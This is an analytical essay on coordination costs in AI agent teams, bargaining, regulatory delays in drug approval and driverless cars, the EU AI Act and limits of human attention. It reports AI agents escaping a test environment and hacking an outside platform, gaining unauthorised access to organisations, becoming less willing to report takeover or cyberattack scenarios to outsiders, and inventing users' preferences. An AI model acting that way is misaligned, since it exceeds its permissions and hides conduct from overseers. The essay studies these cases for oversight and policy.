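### Links and hierarchies

If every agent in a group of n talks to every other agent, there are n(n−1)/2 links. Ten agents have 45 links and a thousand have 499,500, so the second group is 100 times as large but has 11,100 times as many links.

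A hierarchy of n agents needs only n − 1 links, or 999 for a thousand agents, but its managers have to leave things out of their reports. Suppose 1,000 workers each write a page, and two layers of managers condense every ten pages into one. The head of the organisation then reads ten pages, 1% of the length of what the workers wrote. If two workers in different branches have made incompatible choices, the summaries may omit the detail that would reveal it.

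*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, and training rewards them all for the joint result. On long tasks, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If each link between two agents took 12% of their time, nine agents who all talked to each other would spend 96% of their time coordinating, whereas the paper's formula for a hierarchy gives 21%.

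During training, the agents learned to behave much more like a hierarchy. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The lead did more of the building than anyone else and used only 6.5% of its actions to coordinate. The other specialists used 31% of theirs this way, and followed the project by reading the lead's work. Large teams scored best when they spent 15–20% of their time on coordination, and worse with much more or much less.

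### Brooks's law and the parallelisation penalty

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose ten engineers have four weeks of work left and their manager adds five more. For three weeks the newcomers produce nothing while they learn the project, and each takes up half of an experienced engineer's time. The project then finishes almost a day later than it would have otherwise, without counting the extra coordination needed as the possible links between people rise from 45 to 105. If eight weeks of work were left, adding the same five people would let the project finish more than a week earlier.

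Research models represent such losses with a parallelisation penalty, the exponent λ in the equations for ideas and AI research. If L researchers work at once, their effective effort is L^λ.

| λ | Effective effort of 100 researchers | Effective effort of 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 251 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The coordination penalty grows with the number of researchers. At λ = 0.5, fifty researchers do about seven times the work of one. A single researcher who thinks fifty times as fast has nobody to coordinate with, and so may do fifty times the work if experiments keep up. Models that count both as the same increase in L therefore understate what fast AI researchers could do.

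Nobody knows the value of λ for AI research. Forethought uses 0.6 and says it is not aware of good evidence. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier estimates from the economics of growth and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. The estimates were higher in studies that measured research by labour and lower in those that covered only rich countries. At 0.2, a thousand researchers would achieve as much as one working four times as fast. That seems too low for an AI company, which can assign its staff to different problems, whereas firms in separate countries may unknowingly repeat each other's work.

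λ is hard to measure from historical data because research usually gets harder as it advances. If a field doubles its researchers and progress speeds up by only a fifth, the researchers may have hindered one another, or the easy problems may have run out. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests measuring λ by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time.

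Trammell also objects to the formula itself. Like the equations that Chan and colleagues criticised, it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, but no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. He proposes a ceiling on useful research effort, set by "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results.

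An intelligence explosion then depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks the tools have usually kept up with the number of researchers, but that number has never grown as quickly as it could with AI.

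### Experiments with teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and total compute. The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8%, achieved by a team with a central coordinator on financial analysis that could be split into parts. The largest loss was 70%, on planning tasks in which each step depended on the previous ones. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4-fold in teams where a coordinator checked the work.

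Plentiful compute would remove part of this loss. Because Kim and colleagues held total compute fixed, each agent in a team had less to work with, which hurt most on tasks that needed many tools. More compute would not restore the information agents leave out of their messages, a loss Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax". Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so it can't predict very well how a particular team will do.

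Later experiments suggest that teams mostly save time. In Zarov and colleagues' tests, eight specialists raised the score on a set of hard mathematical proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%, but teams didn't help on coding benchmarks. Across a wider set of tests, a single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain, though it took about three times as long. On open-ended problems lasting up to 12 hours, a single agent scored 0.185 and a team with four specialists scored 0.198. Adding four more specialists didn't seem to help, as the team of eight scored 0.181.

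Zarov and colleagues also counted lines of code, which grew as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification, which leave less room for different approaches. The 0.41 exponent is an unreliable estimate of λ because lines of code are a poor measure of progress and the count of specialists leaves out the chief executive, which makes the exponent too low.

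Agents do badly when they don't know what other agents need. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a single agent that knew all the requirements for a change to a program passed 98% of cases in which the requirements clashed. Agents that each knew only their own requirement and worked in parallel passed 38%, even though they could run the final tests. When agents worked in sequence, each handing its work to the next, they recovered much of the difference and used less than a fifth more tokens than the single agent.

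Better communication is not always enough. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A team had one manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program.

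With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

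Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The connection was weaker in the news task. A group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification together with a safety lead, one agent responsible for making the whole program safe and allowed to change any file.

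Paliskara and colleagues found something similar when agents for 4–16 users shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent serving all the users. Among agents using Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The users wanted different things, so bandwidth can't explain the whole shortfall. But teams of four and eight beat the single agent once they had a lead with instructions to rank jobs by value.

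In a simulated clinic, messaging seemed to make agents less effective. Opus 5 agents that shared patient notes but couldn't message each other successfully handled 81% of urgent patients, compared with 69.5% for those that could.

### Do AI agents escape the human limit?

AI agents should avoid the part of Brooks's law that comes from training newcomers. A new copy has the same abilities as the others and can load the project's history immediately, so nobody has to spend three weeks teaching it. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together when AI replaces people. Forethought suggests that copies could share their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, instead of putting everything into words. It guesses that this and other coordination advantages might be worth a factor of 3 to 10.

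Agents can also coordinate poorly because they are identical. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two resources, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. When all nine saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to the larger resource and completed only six jobs. None of the 24 groups completed all eight. When the agents saw different numbers, nine groups completed all eight because the agents no longer all made the same choice. The total number of requests to each resource hardly changed.

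Copies of a model also share blind spots. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain kind of fault 10% of the time will all miss it in one case in a thousand, but three copies that fail on the same cases will all miss it in one case in ten. Trammell makes the same point about discovery, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Giving copies different jobs already helps somewhat. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their findings wrote chip programs with 1–34% lower latency when they also had specialised roles.

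Agents that share memory can see what others have done, but not always what they are about to do. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that could read each other's attempts and notes while translating a program into low-level code. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features. One had claimed the second feature in the notes, but the other hadn't reread them. This was a single run, and a system that reserves tasks automatically could prevent such duplication.

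A long shared history may also hold a group back. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one on three of four tasks, but their progress usually slowed as their sessions grew, even when they communicated. On the one task where parallel agents kept improving, a team that periodically discarded its history still finished 15% ahead. Discarding history loses some of the benefit of shared memory but makes room for fresh ideas.

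Fast reading helps an agent keep up with people much more than with other agents. If every agent reads and writes fifty times as fast, each receives fifty times as many messages an hour, so reading them takes the same share of its time. Among a thousand agents who each write one page an hour, following everything would mean reading 999 pages an hour. Plentiful compute could supply more agents to summarise those pages, but summaries lose detail, as they do in any hierarchy.

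Very large groups can still be productive. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 agents had worked on it largely on their own for 88 hours. Estimating λ from this would require knowing how long 1,000 agents would have taken.

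### Bargaining between firms and states

Firms and governments have to coordinate with others whose aims differ from theirs. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a deal that suited them both. But finding the other parties, negotiating a deal and enforcing it often cost more than the deal is worth. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them.

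In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines everyone having an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks for using their street, and each truck's agent would pay or choose another route. Ten thousand residents could almost instantly form a coalition against a factory. Work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies.

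People can gain by misstating what they would accept, even when bargaining is quick and easy. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. They assumed that negotiating takes no time or effort, so faster agents would face the same limit.

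Hold-outs are an example. Suppose a developer needs ten homes and would pay up to $1 million in total. Nine owners would accept $50,000 each and the tenth $90,000. Krier proposes that owners privately enter their minimums and that software combine these into one offer at a common price, so that exaggerating doesn't increase anyone's payment. But if all ten must agree, the common price has to be at least the highest minimum. The tenth owner can therefore receive $10,000 more by entering $100,000 instead of $90,000. If the owner enters $110,000, the total exceeds $1 million and the deal would fail.

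Krier also proposes taxing people on the prices they name. That would discourage exaggeration, but it requires an authority that can collect the tax, and owners who truly don't want to sell would have to pay for refusing. He accepts that private deals need courts to enforce them and that only states can deal with threats such as engineered pathogens.

States have no court above them, so a government that promises not to misuse its power can later break that promise. Krier argues that public records and automatic audits would give governments more to lose by doing so, but this works only where the government lets the auditors in. If two countries agreed to limit AI training, their agents might draft the treaty in minutes, but each side would still need access to the other's data centres to check compliance.

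The effort of communicating can also be useful. A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that effort shows how much people want something, and that AI has made it trivial to flood employers with tailored job applications. Another reader, in a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, worried that the rich would have the best agents. Krier suggests that governments could give everyone a basic agent, which would guarantee access but not equal bargaining power.

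Today's agents also represent their users unreliably. When Paliskara and colleagues had Opus 5 agents arrange group orders and bookings, the agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of team episodes. Opus 5 also judged which claims were unsupported, and the experiment doesn't show that these claims caused the bad outcomes. But if agents invent their users' preferences, easier bargaining will produce the wrong deals more quickly.

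### Oversight of groups

Poor coordination slows AI teams, which gives people more time to notice what the teams are doing, but it also makes faults harder to trace. In the sepsis experiment, each coder could complete its part as instructed and the finished program could still miss most of the patients, so an investigator reading any one coder's record might find nothing wrong. A safety lead makes faults easier to trace because one agent has the job of checking the whole program. However, if the lead is a copy of the coders, it may overlook the same faults.

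Better coordination removes a limit on what agents can do together, but it may also make them less likely to keep people informed. As Zarov and colleagues trained their agents to succeed as a group, the agents still almost always refused harmful actions. But in two of three test scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack, they became less likely to report what was happening to people outside the group. The researchers suggest this was because training never rewarded such reports, but they didn't test that explanation.

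People could read the messages in all these experiments. If copies of a model shared activations instead, as Forethought suggests, they might lose less information when communicating, but an overseer would need other tools to find out what the copies had agreed. A developer would then have to choose between a faster team and one whose discussions people can read.

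## Rules and permissions

A government could settle that choice by law, for example by requiring that people be able to read all messages between AI agents. Such a rule would add regulatory friction by slowing some teams down.

Some of the delay that rules cause serves their purpose, such as time spent collecting evidence that a drug is safe or hearing from people who would live beside a new power line. The rest comes from queues, sending the same information to several offices, and procedures designed for paper files. An agency can cut this wasted time without learning any less about the drug or the power line.

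Waits for permits can grow suddenly as an office nears its capacity. Suppose an office can process 100 applications a month and they arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average application takes 1/(100 − 90) of a month, or three days, if 90 arrive each month, and 1/(100 − 99), or a whole month, if 99 arrive. So 10% more applications make the process ten times as long, and with more than 100 a month the backlog keeps growing. AI that helps companies produce more applications could therefore make permits slower, unless the office also gets faster. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026).

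Repealing a rule would not shorten delays caused by voluntary caution or slow adoption, though they look similar to delays caused by rules. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its own training in the summer of 2026 out of caution. A hospital that is free to use an AI tool might still take three years to change its routines. The distinction is less clear when a hospital hesitates because it fears being sued.

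### Ten years from first trial to approval

Drug approval is a good test case because companies record how long each step takes. A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before an agency reviews the results. Phase I mostly tests safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in many more patients. The median time from the first human trial to approval rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to an executive of IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers, in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

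Published figures allow a rough split of those 120 months. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months per trial in 2025, or 49 months for three trials. The gaps between trials added up to 17 months in 2024 (Roland, *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, 2025) and grew by three months in 2025 (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026). A normal FDA review takes 10 to 12 months. The remaining 40 months cover setting up trials, treating and observing patients after the last one has joined, and analysing the results.

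| Part of the path | Months | Share | Years left if this part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 49 | 41% | 5.9 |
| Treatment, observation, set-up and analysis | 40 | 33% | 6.7 |
| Gaps between trials | 20 | 17% | 8.3 |
| Agency review | 11 | 9% | 9.1 |

So instant review would save less than a year. The split is approximate because it combines medians with averages, and because many drugs need more than three trials, some of which overlap. But older data give a similar result. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average of 10.5 years for trials and review between 2011 and 2020. Review took 1.3 of those years, so instant review would have left 9.2.

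An FDA pilot programme that began in June 2025 aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months, under the same legal standards as before. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the agency had approved 12 of the 22 drugs it selected, several at least eight months sooner than normal. Eight months is a long time for a patient with pancreatic cancer, but saving it would shorten a ten-year development process by only about 7%.

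Regulators affect the timetable far more by deciding what evidence a company must collect than by how quickly they review it. Some drugs win approval on early indicators instead of final outcomes, and *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates that their clinical development is about three years shorter. This difference is more than twice the length of the review. However, agencies reserve such routes for drugs that look promising and treat serious diseases, and some of those drugs would have had short trials anyway.

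It is harder to say who causes the gaps between trials. The FDA attributes them to companies running each phase as a separate study with its own protocol. In April 2026, then-commissioner Marty Makary said 45% of the time between a Phase I trial and an application is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). If Phase I takes 2.3 years of a ten-year path, that would be about 36 months, almost twice what IQVIA's figures suggest. Makary may have counted administration within trials too, and he was promoting a plan to reduce it. The IQVIA executive blames much of the gap on companies that decide late or don't have staff and money ready, which no change in the law would fix.

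Makary's plan lets the FDA see agreed results while a trial is still running, so the next phase can begin with little or no pause. AstraZeneca and Amgen have each begun a cancer trial of this kind. Removing every pause between phases would cut the path from 10 years to 8.3.

### Nine months for a vaccine

The first volunteer received Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December, 277 days later. This was about 13 times as fast as the median of ten years. The FDA reviewed the application in 18 days, but that explains little of the difference, because such a fast review would save less than a year for a typical drug.

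Moderna saved far more time by preparing each phase while the previous one was still under way. It recruited over 30,000 people for its largest trial in about three months. The US government paid for much of the work and ordered doses in advance, so Moderna could start manufacturing before it knew whether the vaccine worked. The virus also spread so fast that 196 participants, 185 of them in the placebo group, had caught COVID-19 by the end of November. With a rarer disease, the same trial might have taken years to give a clear answer.

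The FDA did insist on safety data covering a median of at least two months after the final dose, because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within weeks. Money and urgency removed most of the other delays but could not shorten this follow-up period.

Moderna's case is unusually favourable. Scientists had already spent years studying related viruses and developing the vaccine's technology, and emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval, which the vaccine received in January 2022. Treatments for COVID-19 often took much longer. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* found that they reached emergency authorisation between 92 and 1,154 days after the World Health Organization declared an emergency. Review took 15 to 271 of those days, and for many products the trials took most of the time.

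### Drugs designed by AI

So far, AI has sped up the work that comes before these ten years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and design a drug for it, rentosertib, which treats a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says it went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. Human testing began in 2021, and the company published results from a small Phase II trial in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air, while those on a placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, and doctors need to know the drug's effects over years.

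Suppose discovery and laboratory tests used to take five years and AI completes them in one. If trials and review still take ten years, the total falls from 15 years to 11. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than one more year.

AI may do more to increase the number of successful drugs than to speed up their development. Among small drug companies, 75% of programmes that used AI succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than for similar programmes without it (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). Phase II success rates were about the same with and without AI, and too few of the drugs had finished Phase III to compare. IQVIA checked each company's use of AI, which makes the evidence more reliable but leaves a small sample.

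*Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024) gives the drug industry's average success rates for 2014–2023 as 52% in Phase I, 39% in Phase II, 64% in Phase III and 86% at the submission stage. Multiplied together, these rates mean that 11% of drugs entering trials succeed. Raising the Phase I rate to 75% would lift this to 16%, yielding 44% more drugs from the same number of candidates, but each drug would still take as long to arrive.

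IQVIA found no improvement in the drug industry's overall speed. That is weak evidence about AI, because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years of development entered trials in about 2015. If trials don't get faster, drugs that AI designs today will mostly reach patients in the late 2030s.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. By February 2026 it said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The cars were as capable in New York as in the states that already allowed them, but that month New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis in the state outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature.

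Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard resistance to self-driving cars as preserving the status quo for its own sake, since the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, which supports the safety claim. The researchers work for the company, but American law requires it to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data.

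Deaths are harder to assess. Americans suffer about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over Waymo's distance. Even with no deaths, a company would need about 240 million miles to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take almost five years to cover that distance, and ten thousand would take six months. Putting more cars on the road shortens the wait, unlike the two-month wait after a vaccine, but a company needs permission to do so.

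California granted permission for driverless cars in stages and kept the power to withdraw it. In August 2023 it let Waymo and its competitor Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, while Waymo kept operating. A single nationwide permission would have spread the technology sooner, but withdrawing it after the accident could also have stopped Waymo, which had the better record.

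Waymo needs permission to run driverless taxis, but it also has to build cars, map streets and learn to drive in snow. A city may therefore have no Waymo service because legislators have been slow to allow it, or because the company plans to launch in other cities first.

### Rules on AI itself

The EU's AI Act lets developers release general AI models without prior approval, but it imposes duties on them. Those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of yearly sales.

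For a company with sales of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. That is a cost in the sense used earlier, and a rich company might accept it to stay ahead. Losing access to the European market would hurt more. Neither penalty makes a developer wait in a queue before training or releasing a model.

The first disputed cases come from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover, among other topics, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Formal proceedings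 could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes both.

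Scannell's reading is closer to the text, since an escaped test model is hard to describe as a product on the market, but the Commission's better fits the Act's purpose, because the duty to reduce risks would mean little if harm to European customers didn't count. Even if the Commission wins, its argument applies only after something has gone wrong outside the company. It would not cover a model that stayed inside the company, even if that model spent a year improving its successors.

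The Act's introductory text also exempts models a company uses only internally, provided the use isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that using a model to build the next commercial one is essential to a product, so the exemption doesn't apply. Until a court decides, the Act mostly governs deployment. It can slow development indirectly, for instance if fear of penalties leads developers to build more secure test environments, which take time and staff.

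Plentiful compute could also give the AI Office far more models to oversee. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and many small companies could pass that threshold if compute became very cheap. The Commission can change the threshold, but raising it would exempt models as capable as the ones the Office supervises now.

### Institutions or competition

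Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. Their view continues the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues don't defend every existing delay. If clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs, for example, they want people to ask how drug testing could be made faster, perhaps by doing more of it in simulation.

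For those who think institutions will limit advanced AI, the best evidence is how long drugs take to develop. Even if AI produced perfect drug candidates tomorrow, most of the ten years of development would remain, and an agency acting alone could shorten only a small part of that by speeding up its review. Recruiting patients faster would mean changing how thousands of hospitals work. The Covid vaccines show that societies can make such changes, but they did so under the pressure of a pandemic and with enormous public spending.

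In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends comparing AI to normal technology unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI improving itself. He thinks that even then no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. That seems right for work that requires a licence or involves treating patients, but it is less clear for AI research, which does neither.

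The opposing view is that such limits won't last, because companies and countries that keep them will lose to those that don't. Medicine offers some support for this. According to Aitken, companies based in China started 3% of the world's industry-sponsored trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023. The US health department responded in July 2026 with a plan to speed up early trials. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) links the plan to growing competition from China and Australia. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026) describes the FDA's real-time trials as part of a broader agenda to make the country more competitive.

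But pressure for faster procedures doesn't always succeed. Trial starts by Chinese companies fell in 2025. The FDA's one-to-two-month reviews reportedly ended within eighteen months, after the commissioner who had launched them left. The health department says the pilot is continuing, but the FDA has selected no new drugs since May. Critics had also said the programme favoured companies that met President Trump's demands, for example on prices. If people think a faster procedure is unfair, it may not survive after the official who introduced it leaves.

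Competition between countries shortens some delays more than others. A country can attract trials by answering applications in a week, and its rivals can copy it, but none of them can make tumours respond sooner. A company that runs its trial abroad still can't sell the drug in the United States until the FDA accepts the evidence. Lowering the FDA's standard would require voters or politicians to accept more risk, which they might do if people saw patients in a neighbouring country being cured.

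AI companies face few binding rules on how they use their own models, so competition has much less to erode there than in medicine, where institutions control access to the market. A developer can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, and one that voluntarily waits may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The argument that competition erodes limits is therefore strongest for AI companies' internal work and weakest for medicine.

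### When delay is a safeguard

Regulatory friction is the one constraint on advanced AI that people can set on purpose. Societies can decide how much evidence a drug or an AI model needs before people rely on it, whereas no law can change how fast cells grow. Because these requirements can be safeguards, someone trying to speed things up can remove one without noticing.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor and kept asking for more, while the company complained to her superiors about the delay. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where it never went on sale. From outside, Kelsey's requests looked like paperwork a reformer would want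 to cut. Her first objections had nothing to do with birth defects, but the delay gave doctors time to discover a danger nobody had been looking for.

Delay also harms people. If a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year arrives a year late, about 10,000 people die whom it would have saved, and usually nobody can name them. Regulators are blamed much more for the harm they allow than for the cures they delay, so they have reason to be too slow. Cutting queues and duplicated forms gets drugs to patients sooner and adds little risk. Cutting the time for observing patients needs a stronger case, because it also reduces what regulators learn about the drug.

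A fixed waiting period would become a greater burden as AI development speeds up. Suppose a law required 60 days of outside testing before any new model's release. A company with one new model a year would spend a sixth of the year waiting. With a new model every three months, it would spend two-thirds of the year waiting, and with one every month, each model would be out of date before its test ended. The company would press harder for an exemption as its development sped up.

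If the law covered only the release of models, a company could use untested models for its own research, and the public would know less and less about the most capable systems. Covering internal use as well would prevent this, but it would require inspectors inside the company before anything had gone wrong. The AI Act's research exemption makes it doubtful that regulators have that power.

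## Human attention

An inspector inside an AI company would soon have more to read than one person could get through. The economist Herbert Simon gave the general reason in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist (2015) excerpts. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

Hapgood (2018) highlights another of Simon's points, that information takes more of the receivers' time than the sender's. A manager can send a ten-page memo to 100 people in a minute, but if each spends 20 minutes reading it, they spend about 33 hours in total. Now that AI can write the memo too, the sender's share of the time is even smaller.

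Simon also argued that a machine reduces the demand for attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An AI that reads a thousand reports and picks out the two that matter meets this condition, but one that writes a thousand reports does not, however good they are.

### What people use attention for

People use their attention to choose goals, check results, give consent and bear responsibility. Checking is the easiest of these to hand over to machines, because whether a result is right doesn't depend on who checks it. If a machine finds more faults than a person does, most people would rather use the machine, as they already do for spelling and arithmetic.

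AI can help people choose goals, and its research judgment is improving. A hospital could ask an AI which of 50 projects would save the most lives and follow its answer. But the choice between saving lives and relieving pain depends on what people value, and many would object to an AI making it for them, even if it argued well. People will probably be glad to let AI choose small goals but will want to choose the large ones themselves.

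An AI that could predict with 99% accuracy whether a patient would agree to an operation would still need the patient's consent. People can save attention by giving permission in advance, but whoever acts on it then has to judge what it covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which an AI reviewer, instead of the user, approves a coding agent's riskier actions. In a test on 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

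Only someone who can pay damages, lose a job or go to prison can bear responsibility, and making an AI more intelligent doesn't make it easier to punish. But responsibility doesn't have to take much attention. An insurer pays for car accidents without watching anyone drive, and a company could pay for its agents' mistakes the same way. This works when money can compensate for the harm, but after a death in surgery, the family will want a person who knew what was happening and can answer for it.

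### When the queue overflows

Suppose a team of reviewers can handle 100 items a day. In the queueing model used earlier for permits, each item takes about 0.1 days to clear when 90 arrive a day and about 1 day when 99 arrive. If AI raises arrivals from 90 to 720 a day, an eightfold increase roughly matching that in merged code at Anthropic, the backlog grows by 620 items a day. After 30 working days, 18,600 items are waiting, which would take the team 186 days to clear. Doubling the team would only slow the growth to 520 a day. Without hiring, the team could keep up only if something else handled more than 86% of the items.

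A much smaller increase can also cause a backlog. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Some of them may have been more productive anyway. But if auto mode caused the whole increase, colleagues who could review 100 changes a day and had been receiving 90 would now receive about 112 and fall behind.

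A long queue does little harm if the unread items are worth little. A team that read only the best 100 of each day's 720 items would lose only the value of the other 620. But someone has to look at all 720 to find the best 100, unless the items come with a reliable sign of quality.

### Thousands of software flaws

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its models to look for security flaws in important software through Project Glasswing. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 findings, most of which no person had confirmed. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws with the status "fixed", 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, and 193 that it had not yet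 reported.

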